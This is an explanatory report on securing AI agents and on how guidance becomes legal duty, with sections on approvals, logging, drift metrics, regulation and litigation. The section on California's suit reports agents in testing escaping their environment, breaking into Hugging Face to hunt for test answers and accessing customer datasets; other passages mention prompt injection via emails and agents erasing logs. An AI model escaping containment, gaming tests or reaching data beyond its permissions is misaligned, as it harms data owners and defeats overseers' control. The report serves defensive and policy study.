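The agencies also want people to approve actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as resetting a system, sending data outside the network or deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that made this decision could exempt itself. Any request to delete logs should wait until a person has reviewed it. For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies would accept approval by several agents. This is a weaker check if the agents run on the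 same model, since they may all make the same mistake.

Human approval can also fail, and it offers little protection unless the approver has the time and knowledge to spot a bad proposal. Knowles (2026), in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*, describes an engineer at Meta who followed faulty advice from an internal agent and exposed sensitive company and user data to other employees for about two hours. The agent only proposed the steps, which the engineer then carried out.

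Until security practices and tests for agents mature, the agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". Our bank could let its agent freeze a lost card immediately, because staff can unfreeze it if the agent is wrong. Closing an account or sending money abroad should require a person's approval, even though this would delay customers. Reversibility is less useful for protecting confidentiality, because the bank can't undo the disclosure of a customer's balance the way it can restore a deleted record from a backup.

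The strictest advice is to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Our bank's agent does not meet this condition because it reads account records. The agencies also suggest that companies consider whether they could simplify or drop a repetitive task instead of giving it to an agent.

Many companies are unlikely to restrict agents this much. More than 80% of Fortune 500 companies use active AI agents, according to Microsoft figures that John cites, and some of those agents presumably handle sensitive data. The guidance describes giving agents more access and independence in stages, which suggests the restriction is a starting point, but it doesn't specify what evidence would justify moving to sensitive tasks. The agencies concede that gaps in current tests make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably, so a company that widens access must rely partly on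 judgement.

### What to log

Limits reduce the damage an agent can do, and monitoring shows what it does within those limits. A useful log covers the prompt, the retrieved documents and every tool call (each use of another program to look something up or take an action). The agencies would also log changes to identities and privileges, and what the agent stores in memory.

Suppose a customer with the reference C-1047 asks our bank's agent for a balance, and the log contains the following entries.

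| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Balance question from C-1047 |
| Retrieval | Help page on balances |
| Tool call | Account look-up for C-1047 |
| Tool call | Account look-up for C-2210 |
| Output | Correct balance for C-1047 |

The question was ordinary and the answer was right, so a reviewer who saw only those two entries would find nothing wrong. The problem is the second look-up, which could come from a software fault or from somebody testing whether the agent will open other people's accounts.

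The log should also name the person the agent acted for. When someone misuses a trusted agent, the action appears under the agent's name and looks legitimate, which can delay detection. The agencies advise keeping agents in environments where they cannot write to the logs, so that a compromised agent cannot erase its traces. They also want several independent monitoring systems to compare what an agent reports with what the system recorded.

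### Measuring drift

Monitoring also has to catch slow changes in the data an AI system receives. The NSA and its partners advise comparing current data with the training data by "meaningful statistical methods", but they don't prescribe a formula. A common choice, long used in credit scoring, is the population stability index (PSI). An analyst sorts the data into groups, or bins, and compares each bin's current share with its expected share:

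PSI = sum over all bins of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The two factors are both positive if a share has grown and both negative if it has shrunk, so their product is positive either way, and increases and decreases cannot cancel out. Suppose our bank tested its agent on a typical month's messages and now compares them with this month's.

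| Topic | Expected share | Actual share | Difference | ln(actual ÷ expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balances | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.15 | −0.357 | 0.054 |
| Cards | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 | −0.182 | 0.009 |
| Loans | 0.20 | 0.40 | +0.20 | 0.693 | 0.139 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | 0.201 |

As a rule of thumb, analysts treat a PSI below 0.1 as little change, 0.1 to 0.25 as moderate and anything higher as major. Small samples can exceed these cut-offs by chance. The PSI also can't be calculated if a bin is empty, so analysts usually merge an empty bin with another.

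At 0.201, the bank should find out why loan questions have doubled. If the cause is an advertisement for a new mortgage, the bank should check that the agent answers mortgage questions well. The NSA and its partners mention another innocent cause, a merger, after which staff start opening different records and a security system may mistake the new pattern for an attack.

The index is almost useless for catching a careful attacker. If 10 out of 10,000 messages were attacks disguised as loan questions, and they replaced ordinary questions about balances, the PSI would rise from zero to about 0.000007. The bank needs separate rules for individual events, such as an alert whenever the agent accesses an account other than the logged-in customer's.

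### Why most alerts are false

Even accurate detection rules produce mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. Suppose a company logs 1,000,000 events, of which 10 are malicious, and its rules catch 99% of malicious events and wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless ones. The rules would produce about 1,000 false alerts and about 10 real ones.

| | Events | Share flagged | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10 | 99% | 9.9 |
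| Harmless | 999,990 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |

About 10 of the roughly 1,010 alerts are real, or one in a hundred. One analyst would need about four weeks to review them all at ten minutes each. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add only a tenth of a true alert on average. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms, and one alert in eleven would be real.

Software usually groups repeated alerts and ranks them, and an analyst starts with the most serious. The analyst reads the surrounding log entries, closes the alert or escalates it, and adjusts the rule if it keeps flagging harmless behaviour. Labels help with ranking, because an odd request for a confidential record deserves attention before an odd request for branch hours. The agencies recommend combining human review with automated analysis, and many companies want AI to do more of the sorting. In Microsoft's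 2026 Data Security Index, 82% of organisations planned to use generative AI in their data-security work, up from 64% a year earlier. An AI system that sorts alerts reads text that attackers may have written, so they can manipulate it as they can other AI systems.

Access limits make reviewing easier. If our bank's agent cannot open another customer's account, a failed attempt is still worth recording, but nobody needs to respond to it overnight.

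### Costs and difficult cases

Logging every prompt may record sensitive questions from employees, such as how to take sick leave for depression or how to complain about a manager. A company can reduce the intrusion by telling staff what it records, hiding names until an alert justifies revealing them, and deleting old entries. But deletion makes investigations harder. Context found its intruder in March, and Vercel published its first notice on 19 April, so a company that kept logs for only two weeks could have lost the start of a similar attack. Vercel had logs of who had read customers' settings, and it found further compromised accounts by searching them more widely.

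The logs also contain copies of the sensitive data that the limits are meant to protect, so they need their own labels and access limits.

The cost of keeping logs depends mainly on scale. If our bank's agent produces 4,000 events a day at 20 kilobytes each, a year of logs takes up about 29 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary phone. Varonis' *State of Data Security Report* (2025) describes an insurance company with 2,000 employees who each enter 20 prompts a day, or 200,000 in a working week. If each entry included 200 kilobytes of retrieved documents, the logs would grow by about 2,000 gigabytes a year. Storing that much is affordable, but many log-analysis products charge by volume, and the agencies warn that agents' logs are often so repetitive that useful signals are hard to extract. One compromise is to keep the full text for a few months and only the times, identities and tool calls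 for longer.

A small company gets fewer alerts but may have nobody available to read them. With 4,000 events a day and the error rate from the example above, our bank would get about four false alerts a day, or forty minutes' work. An alert at 2 a.m. on a Sunday is harder to handle, because none of the bank's two or three technical staff are at work. The bank could pay an outside firm to watch the logs, but that firm would then have access to sensitive data. Automatic limits are more dependable for a bank this size. For example, it could limit the agent to one customer record per conversation and suspend the agent automatically after several refused requests.

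Some agents are useful only if they have broad access. A bank's fraud-detection agent, for example, has to compare thousands of customers' transactions. The bank could give it read-only access and replace customers' names with pseudonyms, revealing a name only when an investigator opens a case. The agencies also suggest separating roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". One agent might read customers' emails, which can contain hidden instructions from an attacker, while a second agent, which can freeze accounts, accepts only requests in a fixed format. This reduces the danger, but an attacker who fools the first agent can still get it to send a false request in the correct format.

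### How many companies use these controls

Most of the available figures come from companies that sell security or management products and funded their own research. Varonis and Cyera examined organisations' systems, as did Concentric AI for its *Data Risk Report* (2025). According to Palmer's *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (2026), CoreView surveyed security leaders about Copilot.

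| Who paid | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Varonis | Systems of 1,000 organisations, 2025 | One company in ten had labelled files; on average, more than 25,000 sensitive folders were open to all staff |
| Concentric AI | Its own customers' data, first half of 2025 | Copilot accessed almost three million sensitive records per organisation |
| Cyera | Hundreds of Microsoft 365 systems, 2026 | 97% of sensitive data had no label; 83% of existing labels were wrong or too low |
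| CoreView | Survey of security leaders, 2026 | Two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot because it might expose confidential data |

Cyera's figures suggest that limits relying on labels will work poorly. If labels on sensitive data are wrong as often as labels in general, only about 0.5% of sensitive data is correctly labelled (3% × 17%). Cyera also says that roughly 40% of the file types companies use, including images and ZIP archives, cannot be labelled. For most companies, correcting permissions would therefore protect more data in the short term than adding more label-based rules.

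Varonis's and Cyera's figures for overexposed data look similar but are not directly comparable, because Varonis counted folders and Cyera counted files, and one folder can hold hundreds of files. Their samples may also be unusual, since both companies offer free assessments, which probably attract organisations that already suspect a problem. Many of the people using Copilot presumably had good reason to see the three million records Concentric AI reported, so that figure is not a count of leaks.

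Varonis found that one account in ten could export all the data in Salesforce, a widely used system for customer records. It also found that every company had at least one such account, but this is less worrying because an administrator may need that access to make backups.

The agencies strongly emphasise giving agents their own identities, using short-lived credentials, masking sensitive fields and reviewing their logs. There is little public evidence of how widely companies use these controls, and none of the figures above measures it.

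The simplest limit is to delay deployment, as some organisations in CoreView's survey did with Copilot. Cyera argues against this because a pause does not correct any permissions. It also says that labelling files by hand takes 6 to 12 months, though it sells a faster method. But a pause does keep exposed files as hard to find as they were before, and a company that uses the time to restrict access to its open folders will have less for an assistant to expose.

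## How a government standard comes to bind a US company

The agencies that recommend least privilege and detailed logs cannot make our community bank adopt either. Their advice becomes a duty only when somebody with power over a company takes it up, such as a customer who writes it into a contract or a judge deciding what a careful business would have done. The Pentagon has used contracts this way for about a decade, and its record shows that the method works well but that officials can easily reverse it.

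### Defence contracts

NIST's Special Publication 800-171 lists security requirements for organisations outside government that hold controlled unclassified information. This is government information that is sensitive but not secret, such as the drawings of an aircraft part. The version the Pentagon uses has 110 requirements, including least privilege. NIST cannot impose them on companies, so the Pentagon imposed them in three steps.

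1. The Pentagon added a clause, numbered 252.204-7012, to its purchasing rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). The clause requires contractors to apply NIST 800-171 to any system of theirs that holds the protected information.
2. Contracting officers put the clause into contracts, and each company that signs accepts the duty.
3. The contractor puts the same clause into every subcontract that involves the protected information, and subcontractors do the same with their own suppliers.

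If an aircraft maker sends a drawing to a machine shop, and the shop sends it to a firm that programs its cutting tools, all three must protect it. The company that sells the shop its paint never receives the drawing, so it doesn't have this duty. The clause also requires contractors to report a cyber incident within 72 hours, as Taft's *Are you CMMC Ready?* explains.

For years the Pentagon mostly took contractors' word that they complied. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was meant to change that by requiring companies to prove their status before they could win a contract. The table combines the Department of War's current rules with the levels and dates that the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) set out in April.

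| Level | Security requirements | Original plan for checking | Since 13 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 basic ones | Self-assessment every year | Unchanged |
| 2 | The 110 in NIST 800-171 | Self-assessment at first, then outside assessors from November 2026 | Self-assessment every three years, with a yearly affirmation |
| 3 | The same 110 and 24 more | Government assessors from November 2027 | Suspended |

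The plan also covered existing contracts. According to Fenwick's *A Contractor’s Primer on New DoD Cybersecurity Certification Requirements*, an agency had to evaluate a contractor's CMMC status before using an option to extend a contract.

The Pentagon suspended the outside assessments four months before they were due to start. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026) notes that the suspension covers all future milestones while officials review the programme. Officials must also remove the assessment requirement from contracts that already include it, according to Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II*. Rulemaking had begun in 2019, and Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) called the reversal a surprise. A small supplier that had already paid an assessor might reasonably hesitate to invest early in the next federal standard.

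The Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses when it asked for comments, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). This is weak evidence about security, because the respondents were contractors affected by the programme. Their complaint that the programme cost small businesses disproportionately more is plausible, since a firm with twenty employees has to meet the same 110 requirements as one with twenty thousand. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the reform task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps by late October.

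The suspension removed a check on compliance, but Clause 7012 still applies, and the Department of War still carries out some assessments itself. A contractor that falsely affirms its compliance risks a case under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses. The law firm Freshfields describes a steady run of settlements in 2025 with companies that had accepted the cybersecurity clauses without investing enough to understand and follow them.

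CMMC does not apply to companies that sell the Pentagon only off-the-shelf products, or to companies that sell it nothing, such as our bank. Its requirements protect information on a company's systems, so the machine shop would have to limit what an AI agent could do with its drawings, but they do not specifically address poisoned training data or stolen model weights.

### AI security in the defence authorisation act

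The US Congress addressed those risks in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI systems the department acquires, and then to amend DFARS, or take similar action, so that contractors have to follow it.

The framework has to cover insider threats, data poisoning, tampering, theft, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. Its requirements should be stricter for systems whose theft or tampering would do more harm. The strictest level, for the most capable systems, must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, which is far more than most commercial software receives.

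Section 1513 applies to any company that agrees with the department to develop, deploy, store or host such a system. It covers the source code, training data and model weights as well as the finished product. If a frontier developer sold the Pentagon the same model it sells to everyone else, it would have to protect weights that its other customers also depend on. The contract might therefore make our bank a little safer, even though the bank is not a party to it.

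A subcontractor has no agreement with the department, so the definition does not obviously include it. The Pentagon would have to pass the duty down through a contract clause, as it did with NIST 800-171. The Secretary must also weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development, so suppliers can cite the statute to argue for lighter terms.

Section 1513 did not bind contractors when the act passed, because it instructs the Secretary and leaves companies' duties to a later change in purchasing rules. In January, Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) described the framework as not yet developed. Congress set no deadline for the framework or the rule, and asked only for a progress report within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. It also wanted the framework to extend existing schemes such as CMMC as far as feasible. Less than a month after the report was due, the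 Pentagon suspended CMMC's outside checks, so an AI framework built on the present version of CMMC would rest mainly on self-assessment.

A separate provision, section 1512, requires a security policy for the department's own use of AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The policy must address data poisoning, unauthorised access and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

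Suppliers may not want to wait for the new clause. The law firm Alston & Bird advised companies that support the government, including those that are not critical infrastructure, to check whether their existing contracts account for the AI-enabled defences that Executive Order 14409 promotes. Some suppliers also face the threat of termination under NSPM-11.

### Emergency powers

A president can bind companies that don't sell to the government if Congress has already granted the power. In Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president obtain information from businesses about the industrial capacity that national defence needs. Wilfully refusing to supply this information is a crime. President Truman had no comparable authority from Congress when he seized the steel mills.

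The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) required developers of "dual-use foundation models" to report to the Commerce Department. The term covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security, for instance by automating powerful cyberattacks. A model still counted if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

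Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A common estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations, about one-seventeenth of the threshold. The duty therefore applied to only a few developers and, for a time, perhaps to none of the models already on sale.

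Those developers had to report their training plans, how they protected the training process and the weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. But the order set no minimum level of protection, so a developer with poor security could have complied by describing it accurately. The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power.

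Critics argued that the Defense Production Act was about factories and supplies, and that Congress had not meant it to support continuous oversight of software. The courts never settled the question. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A later president could try again as long as Congress keeps the statute in force, but companies would have the same reason to doubt that the duty would last.

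### Regulators of particular industries

Regulators can turn advice into something more durable because they supervise the same companies for decades. Their powers vary a great deal between industries.

In banking, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act required regulators to set standards for protecting customers' information. They issued these in 2001 as "guidelines" attached to their regulations. Each bank must have a written security programme and assess its risks. It must also consider a list of measures, including controls that give only authorised people access to customer information, and adopt those it finds appropriate. It must require its service providers by contract to protect that information. If a bank does not comply, its regulator can demand a plan and, if the plan fails, issue an order.

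Ordinary guidance has a weaker effect. Under rules they adopted in 2021, the bank regulators do not take enforcement action merely because a bank departed from guidance. An examiner can still use guidance to decide what to ask, and a bank's poor answers may show that its programme does not meet the 2001 guidelines. A recommendation about AI agents would usually enter a bank examination this way, without a new rule.

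Hospitals, health insurers and the contractors that handle patient records for them must follow the Security Rule, which the health department wrote under a 1996 statute known as HIPAA. The rule requires "reasonable and appropriate" protection, including access controls, so the department can apply it to an AI assistant without amending the rule. The department often investigates only after a breach. The rule generally doesn't cover a fitness app that collects health data for its own purposes.

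Technical standards become law most directly in the electricity sector. A 2005 statute lets an industry body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, draft standards for the high-voltage grid. Once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves a standard, grid operators must follow it, and fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. But the statute excludes local distribution, so the standards do not bind many of the small utilities that Executive Order 14409 is meant to help.

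A regulator can also overreach. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency issued a memorandum telling states to include cybersecurity in their routine inspections of water systems. Three states sued, arguing that the agency had created a new duty without proper rulemaking, and water associations joined them. A federal appeals court put the memorandum on hold in July, and the agency withdrew it in October. Banking examiners have clearer legal authority because their statute mentions the security of customer information.

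An ordinary business such as a furniture shop has no security examiner, and the main legal pressure on it comes from lawsuits and consumer protection law.

### How courts use guidance

In a negligence case, the claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused harm as a result. A company that breaks a safety statute may be negligent for that reason alone. A company is not negligent merely because it departs from guidance, but a lawyer can offer the guidance as evidence of what a reasonable company would have known and done.

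Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known account of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A precaution is reasonable if its burden B is smaller than the probability of harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L:

B < P × L

Suppose our bank could limit its customer-service agent to the logged-in customer's account for $15,000, and that this would cut the chance of a serious leak from 4% to 1% a year. If a leak would cost customers $1 million, the limit prevents an expected loss of 0.03 × $1,000,000 = $30,000 in the first year alone. That is twice what the limit costs, so skipping it looks unreasonable.

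Real cases seldom have such precise numbers, and juries normally hear only about "reasonable care". Guidance helps to provide evidence for both sides of the comparison. If six cybersecurity agencies had warned about agents with excessive access, the bank would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable or that nobody knew a practical remedy.

Following common industry practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the court held tugboat owners liable for lacking radios that would have warned their crews of a storm, although few tugs carried them. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

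*Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012) is closer to our bank's position. Over several days in 2009, thieves took about $589,000 from a building company's account at a local bank in Maine. The bank's software flagged the payments as unusual, but nobody reviewed the alerts. A federal appeals court found the bank's security procedures commercially unreasonable, after setting out federal regulators' 2005 guidance on online banking. The court applied the commercial code for business payments, but the guidance served much the same purpose as it would in a negligence case.

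Compliance can also protect a defendant. In *Guin v. Brazos* (2006), thieves stole a laptop holding borrowers' details from the home of an employee of a student loan company. A federal court in Minnesota rejected the negligence claim, partly because the company had the written security policies and safeguards that the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act required.

Consumer protection law gives officials a similar tool. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the hotel group Wyndham under a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and Wyndham objected that no rule had told it what security to provide. In 2015 an appeals court allowed the case to proceed, noting that an FTC guidebook had advised businesses against many of the practices at issue. The FTC has no authority over banks, but bank regulators enforce the same ban.

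Many companies still escape liability. Customers may be unable to show that a particular leak caused their loss, and many states bar negligence claims for purely financial harm. In federal court, the risk of future identity theft alone is generally not enough for damages. State attorneys general do not face all of these obstacles, so California's case against OpenAI is a better test.

### California's suit against OpenAI

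In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days, that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs of escape in the preceding weeks, and that it learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face reported it. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents were apparently looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets.

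OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out one company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. In a statement quoted in the Associated Press's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), he said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from instructions.

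California's complaint relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. It does not plead negligence, unlike Florida's June 2026 suit over ChatGPT, which includes negligence among its ten counts, according to the National Law Review (2026). The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Federal guidance is not law, so it cannot by itself make a practice unlawful, but it may help a judge decide whether a practice was unfair. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares, and Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct could endanger critical infrastructure.

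Public nuisance is the less predictable claim. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld a nuisance judgment against former makers of lead paint, but in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court refused to extend nuisance law to the marketing of opioids. In a security case, the state would also have to persuade a judge that an intrusion into one company's systems threatened the public at large.

The deception claim may matter most for voluntary standards. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested models in secure environments and monitored them closely, and the complaint alleges that it did not follow its own internal policies. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators after disclosing 27 in public. If the state proves that the assurances were misleading, OpenAI will be liable for promises that no AI security standard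 required it to make. The companies that signed September's voluntary accord have also made public statements that attorneys general can compare with their conduct.

Pusateri's point about other labs would not be a full defence in negligence, for the reason Hand gave about the tugboats, and it does not answer a charge of misleading the public. It is stronger on the question of fairness, because a court will find it harder to identify the precaution OpenAI should have taken if no developer yet knows how to contain such agents reliably. The allegation about missed warning signs avoids that difficulty, since noticing an escape that has been under way for weeks is a more ordinary task than preventing one.

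The federal advice on test environments came out in mid-October, so it cannot show what OpenAI should have known in July, but it could still shape the remedy. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), an appeals court threw out an FTC order because the order required reasonable data security without specifying what the company had to do. That decision does not bind a California judge, but any judge needs terms that a company can follow. The October advice includes some, such as monitoring from outside the test environment and written rules for shutting a test down. If an injunction or settlement adopted them, OpenAI would have to comply, and its competitors would probably take note.

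The penalties alone may not change much. California seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If the court counted one violation per incident, 80 incidents would cost 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. It could instead count one per person OpenAI misled, which would produce a far larger sum. The state also wants any profits from the alleged violations.

The California Attorney General had warned businesses well before the break-in that existing state law applies to companies that develop, sell or use AI. Our bank could therefore face similar claims in its own state if it advertises its agent as secure but gives it access to everything.

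### Insurance conditions

Cyber insurers have no public authority, but they can refuse to cover a company or require improvements first. They usually begin with a questionnaire about security practices, such as whether the applicant requires a second proof of identity at login, keeps offline backups and limits administrators' accounts. Many of the questions resemble government guidance, and the answers affect the price.

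Those answers then become legally important. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an Illinois manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company's application had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. The company agreed to the cancellation. Other policies exclude losses that follow a failure to maintain stated controls, so a customer can pay premiums for years and discover after a breach that the loss isn't covered.

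Insurers are also deciding whether and how far to cover AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A cyber policy may still cover an attack on an AI agent, but the buyer has to read both policies to find out. Large companies can avoid pressure from insurers by bearing their own losses, and small firms by going without insurance.

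### Safe harbours and protected reporting

Some laws reward companies for following a standard. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a business a defence against negligence and similar claims after a data breach if its written security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. The recognised frameworks include NIST 800-171, and a bank can qualify by complying with Gramm-Leach-Bliley. The business has to prove that it conformed, which is another reason to keep good records. The defence does not cover claims for breach of contract.

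Utah has a similar law, while Connecticut's protects a qualifying company only from punitive damages. In health care, a 2021 federal law requires regulators setting a penalty to consider whether the organisation had recognised security practices in place for the previous year. These laws mostly concern general cybersecurity, and the original Ohio list contains no framework specific to AI. A company could therefore qualify for the defence while neglecting the risks specific to AI agents. Some newer state AI statutes offer their own defences.

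The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits for monitoring their own systems for threats and for sharing information about attacks in the ways the act allows. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. The act also exempts such sharing from antitrust law and exempts the shared information from public records requests. Government agencies generally cannot use the information to regulate the lawful activities of the company that shared it.

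Under the act, nobody could sue our bank for reporting a message that had tricked its agent, but customers could still sue over the leak. The act is also limited to threats to the security of computer systems, so it would probably cover an attacker's hidden instructions to an agent, but probably not a false interest rate that the agent had invented.

Geller (2026), in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, reported on 3 November that three dozen business groups had urged Congress to pass a ten-year renewal of the act, which was due to expire in December. The groups included associations of critical infrastructure operators. Their support is unsurprising because the act removes a legal risk for companies and requires nothing of them.

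### Least privilege and the community bank

Suppose our bank has given its customer-service agent a single account that can open every customer's record. Least privilege would limit the agent to the record of the customer who is logged in. The table shows what happens to that recommendation under each route.

| Route | What carries the recommendation | Effect on our bank |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | The cybersecurity agencies' advice on AI agents | None required |
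| Defence contracts | NIST 800-171, through clause 7012 | None, because the bank holds no defence information |
| Section 1513 | A future clause for suppliers of AI to the Pentagon | None directly; the developer of its model may have to protect the weights |
| Emergency powers | Executive Order 14110, now revoked | None; the bank had no very large model or computing cluster to report |
| Bank regulation | The 2001 guidelines on customer information | The bank must consider access controls and adopt those that are appropriate |
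| Courts | Guidance as evidence of reasonable care | Possible liability after a leak |
| Insurance | Questions and conditions in a cyber policy | Higher premiums, or no cover if the bank answered falsely |
| Safe harbour | A state law such as Ohio's | A possible defence, if its state has such a law |

Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, 2026) would not change the table, because a bank can accept the security tools the order offers and still give its agent too much access.

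The 2001 guidelines are the bank's strongest existing obligation, although they were written with employees and hackers in mind. If a stranger can use an AI agent to read somebody else's balance, an unauthorised person has access to customer information, so an examiner would not need to decide whether the agent itself counts as an authorised person. The bank could reply that it considered a tighter limit and judged it unnecessary, but that would be hard to defend when the limit costs $15,000 and the agencies have publicly described the danger.

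The same guidelines require the bank to pass security duties on to its vendor by contract. If the vendor's software works only with a single account that has full access, the bank has to negotiate a change, find another supplier or stop the agent from reading account records. The insurer may ask about this before the examiner does, because a cyber policy usually renews every year, while a healthy bank of this size can go up to 18 months between full examinations.

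## Laws that already impose AI security duties on companies

The most strongly binding guidelines for our community bank date from 2001 and do not mention AI agents or poisoned data. The European Union, China, California and New York have since adopted rules that deal with AI directly. These rules differ in which firms they cover and what they require, and some of the most detailed duties had not taken effect by December 2026.

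### High-risk systems in the European Union

Most duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 depend on what a system is used for. "High-risk" systems include those that screen job applicants, keep power and water networks safe or judge whether a person is creditworthy. If our bank operated in the EU, its customer-service agent would probably not be high-risk, because it only answers questions and blocks cards, but a second agent that scored loan applications would be high-risk.

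Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. The European Commission's *Article 15* lists data and model poisoning, breaches of confidentiality and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err, among the attacks to guard against. For example, an applicant might submit a scanned payslip with faint marks that cause the loan agent to misread the salary. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that protection must suit the risks and circumstances, so a system that scores small personal loans may need less than one that helps run a dam.

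Other articles require two familiar data-centric controls. The company must document where its training data came from, and the system must automatically log events. The company generally has to keep those logs for at least six months.

Most of these duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a system and sells it or uses it under its own name. A bank that built its own AI loan agent would be the provider, even if another company supplied the underlying model. A bank that bought a finished product would be a "deployer", with lighter duties such as following the provider's instructions, assigning people to oversee the system and keeping logs.

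Providers of most high-risk systems check their own compliance before release. National authorities can investigate afterwards and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law firm Cooley reports that it came into force on 27 July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those that control access to essential services such as credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts.

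The delay has a practical justification. Article 15 does not specify how much security is "appropriate", and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in both Article 15 and the Act's other main security provision. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, and the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish them (Data Protection Report, 2026).

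But the delay also lets more systems escape the duties, because those already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until somebody significantly changes their design. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, notes that the amendment clarified this grace period but kept it. A company could therefore launch a poorly protected loan-scoring system in November 2027 and avoid Article 15 for as long as it made no significant changes to the design.

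### The largest models in the European Union

Article 55 of the EU AI Act already imposes a security duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 300 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which exceeds that threshold. The threshold in President Biden's reporting rule, since revoked, was ten times higher than the Act's.

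The developer must test the model against attacks, report serious incidents and provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to do this. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can comply another way but must then show that their method is sufficient.

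The code's security commitment is mainly about theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release, as the security association ASIS International explains. A developer that signs first sets a security goal, which names the attackers it intends to withstand. These have to include outside criminals and insiders. It then adopts measures to meet that goal, such as:

- keeping a register of every device and place that holds the model's weights
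- encrypting stored weights and limiting who can reach them
- screening staff who have access
- hiring outsiders to test the defences

Under the code, a developer can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose. The code also exempts a model less capable than one anybody can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the code might influence expectations of frontier developers worldwide. Most big American developers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta must still comply with Article 55 if it offers a qualifying model in the EU.

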